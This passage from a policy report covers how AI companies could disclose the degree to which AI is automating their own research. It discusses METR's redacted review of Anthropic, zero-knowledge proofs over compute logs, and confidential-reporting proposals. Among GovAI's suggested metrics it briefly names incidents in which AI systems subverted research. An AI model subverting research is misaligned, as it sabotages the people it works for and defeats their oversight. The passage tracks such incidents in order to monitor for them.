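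For its November report, METR analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks, according to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason. Anthropic's earlier statement that AI had not caused a sustained doubling may still be right, since METR's estimate covers all causes. The redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration. They also hid exactly what was driving it, so readers have to take METR's view of AI's role largely on trust.

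The reviewer's terms therefore matter. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each participating company, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (Backlist, *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*). The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed in its public report, but they had no editorial control. This arrangement protects the reviewer's conclusions better than a general veto does. However, a company can still withhold the evidence for a conclusion it dislikes, which may make the conclusion less convincing to readers.

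Cryptography could reduce the need to trust a reviewer. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can show, without revealing secret data, that a calculation on the data gave a certain answer. It would first commit to its job log by publishing a hash of it. A program would then check whether more than 50% of the chip-hours in the log were labelled as AI-run. Anyone could verify from the proof that the program had run correctly on the committed log and returned "yes".

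A single proof of this kind reveals very little to rivals. But if the company proved whether its share was above or below 50%, then kept halving the remaining range, five proofs would narrow the share to a range about three percentage points wide. The proof is also only as accurate as the log, so an auditor would still have to compare some of the log's labels with the agents' sessions.

### Who should see the figures?

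OpenAI argues that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. It plans to keep publishing without such a requirement, while balancing openness against protecting security and proprietary information, but it doesn't say where the balance lies. If a requirement had an undefined exception for proprietary information, companies could leave out compute, the record that rivals and outsiders would both learn most from.

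Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* reports that Anthropic has urged other leading developers to publish measurements similar to its own. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, the company believes any developer of frontier models could use its own data to reproduce Anthropic's automation index and have a third party validate it. Business Today adds that Anthropic wants companies to publish regularly so the public can follow changes. For more sensitive material, Anthropic plans to give its embedded evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Its redaction of METR's report shows that it doesn't think everything a reviewer sees should become public.

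Both companies may also have commercial reasons to prefer that every company publishes, rather than publishing alone. A company that publishes alone gives its rivals information they can use to compete with it, and learns nothing in return. If its rivals have to publish comparable figures, it can learn from theirs. The company with the best methods would still lose more than it gained, so a leader gives up more by supporting a general requirement than a company that is behind does.

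Chan and colleagues at GovAI rely less on public disclosure. They recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly producing industry-wide totals. The metrics they consider promising candidates are the distribution of compute, the capital share, AI's role in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems subverted research. They also want nonprofits and other third parties to estimate compute use and headcount from public sources. This would give the public some information that doesn't depend on what companies agree to release.

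Participants in the workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) generally supported more transparency but did not settle on firm recommendations. They disagreed about whether disclosure should be mandatory and how much information should go to the public rather than to government. Toner and colleagues describe a possible compromise in which the government receives detailed and sensitive information and the public receives more general reports. The US government could collect its share through existing voluntary partnerships with its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or require private disclosure under laws such as the Defense Production Act.

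A legal requirement could also make companies less forthcoming. Some participants with government experience praised companies' willingness to share information informally. Toner and colleagues warn that strict rules could give legal teams more say over what a company shares, and could write into law a list of indicators that later becomes outdated. A national requirement wouldn't bind companies abroad, which could read the published figures without revealing any of their own. Confidential reporting would avoid that problem, but only governments would see the evidence.
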